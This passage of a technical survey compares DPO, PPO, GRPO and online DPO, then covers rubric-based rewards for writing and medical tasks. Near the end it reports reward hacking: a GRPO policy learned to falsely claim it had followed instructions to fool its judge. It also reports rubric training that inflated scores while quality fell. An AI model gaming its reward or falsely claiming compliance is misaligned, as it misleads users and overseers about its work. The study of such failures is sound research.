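Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks in the paper that introduced it. In the most controlled one, the goal was for GPT-2-large to continue the openings of film reviews positively. An existing sentiment classifier provided both the true reward and the preference labels, so the researchers could measure how much true reward each method achieved at a given distance from the reference model. DPO achieved more than PPO at every distance. It also outperformed a version of PPO trained on the classifier's scores.

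A faulty reward model can't explain that last result, because this version of PPO used the exact reward instead of a learned one. Both methods optimise the same penalised objective, so PPO must have failed to find the best policy. The researchers had already normalised the rewards and tuned PPO's settings beyond those of the public code. The experiment is good evidence that PPO was hard to run well in 2023, but weak evidence that learning a reward does harm.

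For summaries of Reddit posts, they used GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, and the human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 then judged each model's summaries against ones written by people. DPO won about 61 percent of the time and PPO 57 percent, each at its best sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. At high temperatures PPO's win rate could fall to that of the original GPT-J, while DPO's was much less affected. The researchers had barely tuned DPO's $\beta$. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36 percent of the same kind of comparison and PPO won 26 percent.

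They then had both GPT-4 and people compare DPO's summaries directly with PPO's, to check GPT-4's judgments against people's. When the instructions asked GPT-4 only which summary covered the important information better, DPO won 47 percent of the time. When they also asked which was more concise, DPO won 54 percent. Human volunteers preferred DPO 58 percent of the time, so the researchers used the second set of instructions for their main results. That was a reasonable choice, but adding one criterion to the instructions changed which method seemed better.

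The dialogue experiment compared DPO with a stand-in for PPO rather than PPO itself. The researchers trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 conversations. They found a public model trained with PPO on the same data, but no prompt or temperature they tried made it better than the base Pythia model. Instead, they sampled 128 answers to each question and had a reward model pick the best. DPO did as well as this or better, and did not require generating 128 answers each time.

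### PPO with better settings

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked why DPO led many academic benchmarks while the most successful commercial assistants, ChatGPT and Claude, were trained with PPO. They suspected that academic researchers were running PPO badly, and looked for the settings that affected its performance.

Xu and colleagues rescaled the advantages, the gaps between actual and expected scores, within each batch of responses. They also used much larger batches and updated the reference model to slowly follow the policy instead of keeping it frozen. The table shows the effect of adding these changes one after another. A reward model not used in training scored the dialogue. The programming column gives the share of introductory problems from the APPS benchmark that a 34-billion-parameter model solved within five attempts.

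| Version of PPO | Dialogue score | Programming problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, before PPO | 0.532 | 38.6% |
| Basic PPO, batches of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% |
| With rescaled advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% |
| With larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3% |
| With a slowly moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% |

On dialogue, basic PPO already gave most of the benefit. On programming, it cut the starting model's success rate by more than half, and raising the rate clearly took all three changes together. Testing only basic PPO on code would have made DPO look better, since a form of DPO solved 34.2 percent of the same problems.

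With the improved settings, PPO beat DPO on every task. The table also includes iterative DPO. In each round of this method, the model writes new responses, a reward model or a set of program tests labels them, and DPO runs again. The dialogue and safety results come from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and the programming results come from the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama.

| Task and measure | Starting model | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
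|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, reward-model score | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safety, share of safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Safety, helpfulness score | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | 1.69 |
| APPS, introductory problems | 38.6% | not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| APPS, competition problems | 3.9% | not tested | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| CodeContests | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

GPT-4 also compared the dialogue models' answers directly. PPO won 42 percent of its comparisons with DPO and lost 30 percent, and the rest were ties. Against iterative DPO, PPO won 36 percent and lost 28 percent.

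The most striking result is DPO's collapse on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems. After one pass over the data, the DPO model wrote meaningless fragments of code. But PPO had a perfect reward in this experiment, because Xu and colleagues gave it 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 for one that didn't. DPO trained on pairs of correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, which the model hadn't written itself. The results therefore show what happens when a developer who has a checker turns its output into preference pairs, not how a learned reward model would have done on code. PPO's lead was also smaller with smaller models. At seven billion parameters, the PPO model solved 29.4 percent of the introductory problems, slightly fewer than the starting model's 30.0 percent.

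### Why DPO failed in these tests

Xu and colleagues attribute DPO's weaker results to the mismatch between the preference pairs and the text the model would write itself. They prove that every policy PPO can find from a learned reward also minimizes the DPO loss, but so do other policies, because the loss does little to constrain responses missing from the preference pairs. In a small test with eight prompts and eight possible responses, DPO raised the probability of one missing response from 0.11 to 0.23. The learned reward also overrated missing responses, but the KL penalty kept PPO from moving towards them.

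They tested the explanation on the safety task by reducing the mismatch in several ways. In the dataset, the preferred response is the more helpful one if both are safe, and the safer one otherwise. The starting model had been trained on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers.

| Training on the safety pairs | Safe answers | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.6% | −2.62 |
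| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO, after fine-tuning on safe responses from the dataset | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| DPO, with pairs of two unsafe responses removed | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| DPO, with pairs of two safe responses removed | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, one round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |

Fine-tuning the starting model on text like that in the pairs raised safety by 16 points, which supports the mismatch explanation. Rafailov and colleagues recommend this step when the model that wrote the responses is unavailable. Removing the pairs of two safe responses also made the model safer, but much less helpful, because those pairs had taught helpfulness. Mismatch can't be the full explanation, though, because iterative DPO learned from the model's own responses and still ended far below PPO on helpfulness.

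### Data, reward model and algorithm, one at a time

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, started from Tülu 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, and changed one component at a time, so their comparison of algorithms also shows how much the other choices matter. They measured the results on 11 benchmarks in six skill categories, on which the starting model averaged 56.8.

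The choice of preference data had the largest effect. Across 14 datasets used for DPO training, the model's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. The worst dataset consisted of votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots. Training on it lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. The best was a version of UltraFeedback in which a language model scored each response on several separate qualities. Dataset size mattered less, as training on the 9,270 pairs in HelpSteer, which also has scores for separate qualities, worked as well as training on 158,530 pairs from Anthropic's dialogue dataset.

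The choice of algorithm mattered less. On five datasets, with the same starting model and labelled pairs, PPO's average was 0.1 to 1.2 points higher than DPO's, and 0.7 points higher overall. The lead was consistent enough to be statistically significant. Its size varied by skill, as shown by the changes from the starting model, averaged over the five datasets.

| Skill | Change with DPO | Change with PPO | PPO's lead |
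|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | +4.9 | +5.0 | +0.1 |
| Truthfulness | +5.8 | +3.3 | −2.5 |
| Reasoning | +0.7 | +2.0 | +1.3 |
| Coding | −1.6 | +1.3 | +2.9 |
| Safety | −4.2 | −2.0 | +2.3 |
| Factual knowledge | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Several of these averages each depend heavily on a single dataset. PPO's lead on safety comes almost entirely from the Chatbot Arena votes, which damaged the DPO model more than the PPO model. DPO's lead on truthfulness comes largely from the Nectar dataset. On UltraFeedback, the best of the five datasets, PPO was more truthful by 2.2 points. Ivison and colleagues noticed that PPO models were much more likely to write out their steps, which may explain the difference in reasoning.

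Better reward models brought little or no overall improvement. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the trained model's overall average from 62.2 to 62.8. Nearly all of the gain came from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where accuracy rose from 53 to 58 percent. Training the smaller reward model on a wider mix of data raised its score on RewardBench from 61.0 to 79.8, but the model trained with it was slightly worse. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues also found a weak link between a reward's accuracy and the quality of the resulting model in their summarisation experiments.

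Unlike plain DPO, PPO can learn from unlabelled prompts, which helped on a narrow task. When Ivison and colleagues trained on unlabelled GSM8K questions with the large reward model, accuracy rose from the starting model's 46 percent to 62 percent. Adding general maths and coding prompts, however, didn't improve the overall average. The researchers recommended PPO with a large reward model, and got a similar ranking on Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, where DPO averaged 64.1 and the best PPO model 65.8.

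### Fresh answers from the current model

PPO uses a separate reward model and fresh responses, and plain DPO uses neither. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) added both to DPO. They ran online DPO, using a reward model to pick the best and worst of several answers to each prompt.

Tajwar and colleagues first used artificial tasks with known right answers. In one, the preference labels favoured the shorter of two responses, so the ideal response was extremely short and the reference model almost never produced it. Online DPO learned this task faster than offline DPO and reinforcement learning, and reached a better result. In another, the labels favoured responses close to the average length in the data, which the reference model already wrote often, and all the methods did about equally well. Fresh responses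 therefore help most when the reference model rarely gives the best answers. The paper claims only that online DPO is worth trying, not that it always beats PPO.

Tajwar and colleagues' experiments also show one way offline DPO goes wrong. The DPO loss falls when the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, even if both become less likely. For example, if the chosen response falls to half its original probability and the rejected one to a tenth, the odds between them improve fivefold and the loss drops. They saw both probabilities fall when they trained a small Pythia model on the AlpacaFarm dataset. The lost probability went to responses outside the data, which may be good or bad. When they trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, by contrast, the chosen responses became more probable. They think this is because the larger model had more capacity and because the two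 responses in each pair often came from models of different ability, and so differed more clearly.

### Offline DPO, online DPO and reinforcement learning on the same tasks

The most informative recent comparison is in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025). Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 model with eight billion parameters on a task with checkable answers and on a task without them. For maths problems, a program checked the final answer. For questions that real users had asked ChatGPT, an open reward model called Athene-RM-8B scored the responses.

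For reinforcement learning they used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a simpler relative of PPO that has become common for training models to reason. It has no value function. The policy writes a group of responses $y^1, \dots, y^N$ to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each response's reward with the group's average:

$$A(y^i) = r(x, y^i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r(x, y^j).$$

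Responses with a positive $A$ become more probable and those with a negative $A$ less probable. DPO used the same rewards to form pairs of responses, matching the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring on the user questions and a correct one with an incorrect one on maths. In offline DPO, the starting model wrote all the responses before training began. In online DPO, the current model wrote new ones at every training step. In a semi-online version, the responses came from a copy of the model that the researchers updated every few steps.

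The first two columns below give the share of maths problems solved. The others give results on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which a language model judges answers to general questions. Lanchantin and colleagues used both an older GPT-4 and GPT-4o as judges.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
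| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, refreshed every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO was clearly the worst of the trained models on every measure. Once DPO had fresh responses, it matched GRPO on maths and mostly beat it on general questions. Offline DPO's weakness in this experiment therefore comes from its fixed data, not its loss function. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, iterative DPO failed to improve on the starting model for code despite nearly perfect labels. One possible reason is how the two teams built their pairs. If all five of the model's attempts at a problem failed, Xu and colleagues used a correct program from the dataset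 as the chosen response. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped such problems, so every response in their pairs was one the model could write.

In the maths task, online DPO's response lengths could collapse if the researchers kept the reference model frozen, and training sometimes diverged suddenly. On general questions, responses grew longer because the reward model favoured length, so the researchers chose the final version of each model by its reward after correcting for length. Training only on general questions also reduced the model's accuracy on Math500 from 47.4 to 35.0 percent, so a model can improve in judged quality while getting worse at other tasks.

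The choice of judge matters here too. On Arena-Hard, online DPO scored 3.7 points higher than GRPO when the older GPT-4 was the judge, but 3.9 points lower when GPT-4o was. The same difficulty arises in *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which covers a recent family of open models and compares offline, length-normalised and online DPO. It uses different automated judges during development than in its final evaluation, and warns that scores are comparable only within a single table.

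How often the model should write new responses is less settled. *Humanline* (2025) compared offline and online DPO using the same prompts, the same reward model and about the same amount of data. Results were best when the model wrote new responses every 32 steps, while doing so at every step was slower and gave worse results. Lanchantin and colleagues saw little difference between writing new responses every 10 steps and at every step. In both studies, the model learned from slightly outdated responses with little or no loss, which makes online DPO faster.

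These comparisons are fairer than earlier ones, but the methods still don't receive quite the same information. Zhang and colleagues point out that comparing plain DPO with a method that uses a reward model mixes the effect of the algorithm with that of the extra model. They recommend giving the methods the same reward model, prompts and number of generated responses. Lanchantin and colleagues meet the first two conditions, because the reward model labelled the offline pairs as well. But they labelled many more responses for the online methods, so part of those methods' advantage may come from the extra labels.

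### How much the variants of DPO differ

Researchers have proposed dozens of changes to the DPO loss, often claiming to beat the original. If one of them closed the gap with PPO, a developer could keep the simplicity of offline training. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) compared eight direct alignment methods, including DPO and IPO. They tuned each with the same care, trying at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates.

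GPT-4o judged summaries of Reddit posts written by a Llama 3.2 model with three billion parameters. The model won 35.6 percent of comparisons before preference training and between 87.2 and 92.6 percent after training with one of the eight methods. With DPO, it won 91.2 percent. The choice of method therefore made little difference compared with preference training itself.

Llama 3.1 8B was also trained with eight methods and tested on Arena-Hard, a harder set of general questions. Four of the methods, including DPO and IPO, learn only from the difference between the scores of the two responses in a pair. These won between 19.0 and 21.5 percent of comparisons. The other four, which push each response's score up or down separately, won between 13.5 and 17.3 percent. The researchers' explanation is that a loss based on differences ignores the overall level of the scores for a prompt, as the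 Bradley–Terry model does. The other losses also try to move this level, which may use up capacity that the model needs for ranking difficult pairs. DPO was among the best methods, and the differences within the better group were small enough to be chance.

The study also shows how much tuning can distort a comparison. ASFT, one of the eight methods, originally had no $\beta$. When Gorbatovski and colleagues added one and tuned it, ASFT's win rate on summaries rose by 43.4 points. A new method may look much better than DPO only because it was tuned more carefully.

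Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, reached a similar conclusion with a different design. Li trained Qwen 2.5 models on school maths problems with DPO and 19 variants, with five runs each and settings such as $\beta$ and the learning rate kept fixed. No variant was significantly better than DPO, but the test was strict because it corrected for 19 comparisons. The best variant, ORPO, averaged 53.9 percent against DPO's 49.8, a large difference that was still not significant. SimPO was 11.5 points worse than DPO on the small model, but at seven billion parameters it was the best offline method, at 85.8 percent against DPO's 83.9. A ranking from a small model can therefore be misleading for a larger one.

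### Subjective tasks compared with code and mathematics

If DPO suited tasks whose quality is hard to define, it should compare better with reinforcement learning on dialogue and writing than on code and maths. The 2024 results seem to fit this prediction. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, DPO was moderately behind PPO on dialogue and failed completely on competition programming. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, the two methods tied on following instructions, while PPO led by 2.9 points on coding and 1.3 on reasoning.

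Both patterns are weaker than they look. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the reward changed along with the task, because PPO used a learned reward on dialogue and test results on code. Reinforcement learning should do particularly well with a perfect reward, regardless of how good DPO is. Ivison and colleagues' instruction-following category combines AlpacaEval, where a model judges the overall quality of answers, with IFEval, where a program checks whether answers obey explicit instructions. On AlpacaEval 2 alone, the closest of their benchmarks to a subjective task, PPO led by 3.4 points on average. DPO helped the model most with instructions and truthfulness, but so did PPO, so this reflects what preference data can teach rather than a special strength of DPO.

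Lanchantin and colleagues' results allow a better test because they treated the two kinds of task alike. Accuracy points and win rates aren't comparable, but the share of GRPO's improvement over the starting model that offline DPO achieved can be compared across tasks. On Math500, DPO gained 6.3 points and GRPO 10.7, a share of 59 percent. On NuminaMath the share was 51 percent. On general questions, it was 54 percent on AlpacaEval and 27 percent on Arena-Hard with the older GPT-4 as judge, and 50 and 39 percent with GPT-4o. By this measure, offline DPO did no better on the subjective task than on math, and on Arena-Hard it did worse.

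Other recent experiments cover only tasks where a program can check the answer. With Qwen 2.5 at 1.5 billion parameters, Li's best reinforcement learning method solved 58.0 percent of school maths problems, plain supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions 54.4 percent and DPO 49.1 percent. At 0.5 billion parameters, DPO was slightly ahead of reinforcement learning, by 34.0 to 32.5 percent, and Li didn't run reinforcement learning on the models above 1.5 billion. On competition maths and general reasoning, which the 1.5-billion-parameter models hadn't trained on, the methods differed by about half a point. *Programming by Backprop* (2025) trained Llama 3.1 on an arithmetic task and found DPO considerably better than supervised fine-tuning, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, better still. In both studies, reinforcement learning had an edge over DPO on the tasks it trained on, except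 at 0.5 billion parameters.

Online DPO comes closest to the prediction. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, its maths results were within a point of GRPO's, and on general questions it was ahead on three of the four measures, by between 3.7 and 7.9 points. Its loss uses only which of two responses scored higher, whereas GRPO also uses the size of the scores. Ignoring the size could help when the scores come from an imperfect reward model, though Lanchantin and colleagues didn't test this explanation. But online DPO needs something to judge each new response, and these experiments used a separate reward model, which DPO was meant to make unnecessary.

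## Experiments on writing and other tasks without a checkable answer

Stories, advertisements and medical advice can be good in many ways, and no program can check them, so they are the most direct test of whether DPO suits tasks whose quality is hard to define. Since 2025, many researchers have trained models on such tasks with reinforcement learning, using rewards based on a rubric. A person or a model writes the rubric, a list of criteria for a good response, in ordinary language. A language model then scores each response against it, and GRPO or a similar algorithm trains the policy on the scores. Developers don't have to collect human comparisons or fit a reward model to them.

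### How a rubric becomes a reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this method for medicine and science, with about 20,000 prompts in each field. For each prompt, a strong language model reads the question and a reference answer, then writes 7 to 20 criteria and labels each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.

One medical question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full deficit of 780 milliequivalents (mEq) but recommends giving only about 150 at first, because rapid correction can cause complications. The rubric has seven criteria, shortened here.

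| Criterion | Category | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula for the deficit | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows the steps leading to 780 mEq before giving the safer dose | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | Important | 0.7 |
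| Reads the test result as a sign of severe acidosis | Optional | 0.3 |
| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | Pitfall | 0.9 |

The policy, a Qwen 2.5 model with seven billion parameters, writes 16 responses to the question. GPT-4o mini then judges each response on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j},$$

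where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 otherwise. The weights here add up to 5.3. A response that meets every criterion except the recommended dose therefore earns $4.3/5.3 = 0.81$, although the dose is what the question asked for. GRPO then updates the policy with these rewards.

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) compares a single pass-or-fail verdict with a rubric that averages verdicts on several criteria. A single verdict from an unreliable judge can have a variance of up to 1/4. The average of $K$ verdicts with independent errors has a variance of at most $1/(4K)$, or 1/32 for eight criteria. In practice a judge's errors are often correlated, which reduces the benefit. A rubric also gives partial credit to incomplete responses, so it helps only if the reduction in noise outweighs this distortion.

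Gunjal and colleagues also tried a looser version, which did best overall, in which the judge uses the whole rubric to give the response one mark from 1 to 10. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the model trained this way scored up to 31 percent higher in relative terms than one trained on the judge's marks without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the relative gain was up to 7 percent. GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, so this gain can't come from merely getting higher marks from the judge.

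In a further experiment, they trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, judge's mark alone | 23.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, judge compares with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, model-written rubric without a reference answer | 32.0% |
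| Reinforcement learning, human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics made a large difference compared with an unaided judge and a smaller one compared with a judge that had a reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues argue that reward models trained on preferences need many comparisons and pick up superficial features such as length. But they didn't train a policy with either such a reward model or DPO, so the study doesn't help in choosing between the two.

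### Rubrics for writing

*Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) trains Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters on writing tasks ranging from legal and business documents to literature. For each of 19,000 requests, a larger Qwen3 model lists 15 to 20 important qualities, merges them into five to eight, and describes what a poor, middling or excellent response looks like on each. The same model scores the responses, and the reward is the total score divided by the highest possible total.

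Zhao and colleagues also add the rubric to the prompt, so the policy has the criteria when it writes. For new requests, a small model trained on the rubrics writes one. On WritingBench, a benchmark of 1,000 writing requests with its own scoring model, the smaller policy's score rose from 0.681 to 0.863 and the larger's from 0.713 to 0.871. LongWriter-Zero, a 32-billion-parameter model trained for long texts, scored 0.802. Four human experts, who didn't know which model had written which text, also preferred the results, and their average score for the smaller model rose from 0.546 to 0.708.

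Supervised fine-tuning with rubrics in the prompt produced about three quarters of this improvement, raising the smaller model to 0.816, and reinforcement learning produced the rest. Fine-tuning without rubrics reached 0.725, and fine-tuning with rubrics that the larger model wrote in one step reached 0.719. The rubrics therefore helped mainly as instructions, and only when a careful procedure had produced them.

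Zhao and colleagues didn't train a model with DPO, but their comparison includes Suri-I-ORPO, an existing seven-billion-parameter model trained with ORPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. It scored 0.497, below the untrained Qwen3 models. It had a different starting model and different training data, so its low score is weak evidence about preference training.

### Criteria that stop distinguishing answers

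A fixed rubric becomes less useful as the policy improves. GRPO learns only from differences within a group of responses, so a criterion that every response satisfies adds the same amount to each reward and cancels out. On Gunjal and colleagues' medical and science data, *CriPO* (2026) found that ordinary GRPO improved quickly at first, then more slowly and less steadily.

In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) replaced rubric criteria while training a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write scripts for animated and live-action videos. The Qwen3 model writes eight scripts for each request, and a judge model scores them against a rubric for that request. If all eight earn full marks on a criterion, GPT-5.4 looks for remaining differences between the scripts and writes a new criterion to replace it. The judge then rescores the same scripts before the Qwen3 model is updated.

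In one example, all eight scripts for a ghost story included the elements the request required. The new criterion was whether the ending explained the earlier clues. One script kept full marks because its ending did. Another got zero because it revealed the ghost to be a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained.

GPT-5.4 judged the results on 596 new requests, using 12 fixed measures. The starting model averaged 63.7 out of 100, a model trained with fixed rubrics 72.0, and one trained with replaced criteria 75.8. Training with criteria that targeted flaws worked better than training with criteria that rewarded good qualities, which averaged 74.0. Supervised fine-tuning on reference scripts lowered the score to 44.0, apparently because the model overfitted. Five doctoral students in computer science also compared 60 pairs of scripts. The majority preferred the script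 from the replaced criteria in 38 pairs and the script from fixed rubrics in 13. Gains were small on a separate split of WritingBench, where the starting model scored 8.22 out of 10, the model trained with fixed rubrics 8.26, and the one trained with replaced criteria 8.34. DPO wasn't among the baselines, so these results compare one form of reinforcement learning with another.

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on short fiction with a fixed rubric. The reward climbed almost to its maximum, but the stories' win rate against the starting model didn't improve consistently. The trained model repeated phrases and sometimes inserted words in other languages. With training on a single criterion, the stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 training steps and then declined.

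Their method therefore adds a new criterion every 100 steps and gives it half the total weight, dividing the rest equally among the earlier ones. The judge is a frozen copy of the starting model, a choice that assumes judging is easier than generating. It compares stories in pairs instead of scoring each one separately. With eight stories per prompt, a story that beats five of the other seven on a criterion scores 5/7 on that criterion. The table shows the effect of each of the two changes separately, measured by win rate against the starting model on FictionBench, with GPT-5.2 as judge.

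| | Judge gives marks | Judge compares pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria from the start | 57.5% | 69.6% |
| A new criterion every 100 steps | 55.7% | 73.9% |

Comparing pairs of responses helped far more than adding criteria gradually, but on HealthBench adding criteria gradually helped more. There, a fixed rubric improved the score by 8.3 percent when responses were marked individually. Adding criteria gradually improved it by 13.4 percent with individual marks and 14.6 percent with pairwise comparisons. Motwani and colleagues suggest that medical criteria, such as whether a response lists a treatment's side effects, are easier to mark in isolation than the plot of a story.

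Comparing stories therefore gave a better signal than scoring them, but the paper used that signal for reinforcement learning and didn't include DPO in its main comparisons.

Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the starting model's 70.5 percent of the time. The annotators didn't compare the trained model's stories with those from the fixed-rubric method, so the evidence for the advantage over that method comes from automated judges. One of these judges, Claude Opus 4.5, preferred the trained model's stories to the starting model's in 59 percent of pairs but gave them a slightly lower average score, 40.0 against 40.8.

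### Reward models that write out their reasons

Training a reward model to analyse two responses in writing before choosing between them is another way, besides a rubric, to get more from a judge than a single number. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) did this for stories, starting from more than 4,000 pairs that professional screenwriters had compared.

The screenwriters had recorded only their choices, so Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the reasoning. It analysed each pair twice, with the stories in opposite orders. Li and colleagues kept an analysis only if both verdicts matched the screenwriter's, which left about 1,400 examples for supervised fine-tuning. They then trained the reward model further with GRPO, giving it a reward of 1 for choosing the preferred story and −1 for choosing the other. This stage used the remaining human pairs and new pairs on which several commercial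 models agreed.

On 500 new pairs labelled by screenwriters, the 32-billion-parameter version agreed with the screenwriters 68.3 percent of the time, compared with 62.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 60.0 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model of the same size agreed 54.1 percent of the time, which is barely distinguishable from guessing on 500 pairs.

Li and colleagues then trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to continue stories. In each group of responses, they chose one at random as a reference and gave each of the others a reward of 1 if the reward model preferred it to the reference and −1 if not. On 300 new prompts, human annotators preferred the trained model to the same model before reinforcement learning 72.4 percent of the time, and to Gemini 2.5 Pro 59.1 percent of the time. Between two versions that differed only in the reward model, they preferred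 the one trained with written reasoning 62.7 percent of the time.

This experiment had no DPO baseline either, but the ordinary reward model's weak result suggests that DPO may do poorly on the same stories, because DPO's implicit reward rests on the same Bradley–Terry assumption. Plain DPO also has no step in which a model can reason about why one story is better, though a developer could still use a reasoning reward model to label pairs for DPO.

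### DPO and reinforcement learning with the same rubrics

Rubrics can be used with DPO as well as with reinforcement learning. *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026) scores several responses against a rubric, then trains with DPO, using the best as the chosen response and the worst as the rejected one. It drops pairs that differ by more than 100 words, so that length doesn't decide the preference. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares checklists with trained reward models for choosing such pairs, and favours checklists. *RubricOpt* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the preference pairs fixed and shows the model a rubric during DPO training. This can beat ordinary DPO, but the results vary by model and dataset, and some are worse.

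In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) compared DPO and GRPO directly by training a seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with both methods, using each of four rubric-based reward models. Two were earlier eight-billion-parameter models, Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM, which compare responses in pairs. The other two were versions of Liu and Wang's own four-billion-parameter model, ReVeR, which scores each response separately and can run short programs to check requirements such as word limits. For DPO, the reward model picked the best and worst of eight responses to form a training pair.

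In the table below, the first two results columns are averages over four benchmarks, three of which test whether responses follow explicit instructions. The other two columns give style-corrected scores on the fourth, Arena-Hard, which is the closest of the four to a subjective task.

| Reward model | Average, DPO | Average, GRPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 53.9 | 53.9 | 53.1 | 53.1 |
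| Rubric-RM | 55.1 | 55.1 | 52.5 | 54.0 |
| Rubric-ARM | 55.5 | 51.8 | 53.4 | 55.6 |
| ReVeR, supervised fine-tuning | 57.9 | 56.6 | 54.8 | 52.5 |
| ReVeR, further reinforcement learning | 57.4 | 57.4 | 54.0 | 54.6 |

On average, DPO matched GRPO with two of the four reward models and beat it with the other two. On Arena-Hard, the more subjective benchmark, GRPO did better with three of the four. Most of the gaps were only a point or two, and the choice of reward model mattered about as much as the choice of algorithm.

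DPO had its largest lead over GRPO when Rubric-ARM was the reward model, because the GRPO policy learned to claim that it had followed the instructions. Of its 541 responses to the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, 56 explicitly claimed compliance, compared with one from the starting model. GRPO lowered strict accuracy on IFEval from 72.1 to 63.4 percent, while DPO with the same reward model raised it to 73.9 percent.

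A likely reason is that DPO exploits the reward model's weaknesses less. The starting model rarely claims to have complied, so pairs sampled from it would contain few such claims. GRPO, however, can reinforce a rare trick until it becomes common. DPO may therefore be safer when a developer has an easily fooled judge and can't improve it. With the ReVeR models, whose judge could count words by running a program, the trick hardly appeared and the two algorithms performed similarly.

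None of these studies ran the equivalent experiment on creative writing, in which the same judge would label pairs for DPO and score responses for GRPO, and human readers would compare the results. *RLMR* (2025) also trains models for creative writing, but its baselines are other reward designs for GRPO. Good results from rubric training therefore show that reinforcement learning can work on subjective tasks, but not that it works better than DPO.

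### How rubric rewards go wrong

Some of the reported gains may reflect agreement between the judges used in training and evaluation. GPT-4o mini scored responses in both Gunjal and colleagues' training and their HealthBench evaluation, so a policy that learned to get high scores from that judge would also do well on the test. Tian and colleagues used different judges for training and testing, but GPT-5.4 both wrote the training criteria and scored the final scripts. Human evaluations of scripts, stories and other writing make it unlikely that this agreement explains all the gains, but these evaluations are much smaller than the automated ones, and the students who compared scripts were not professional writers.

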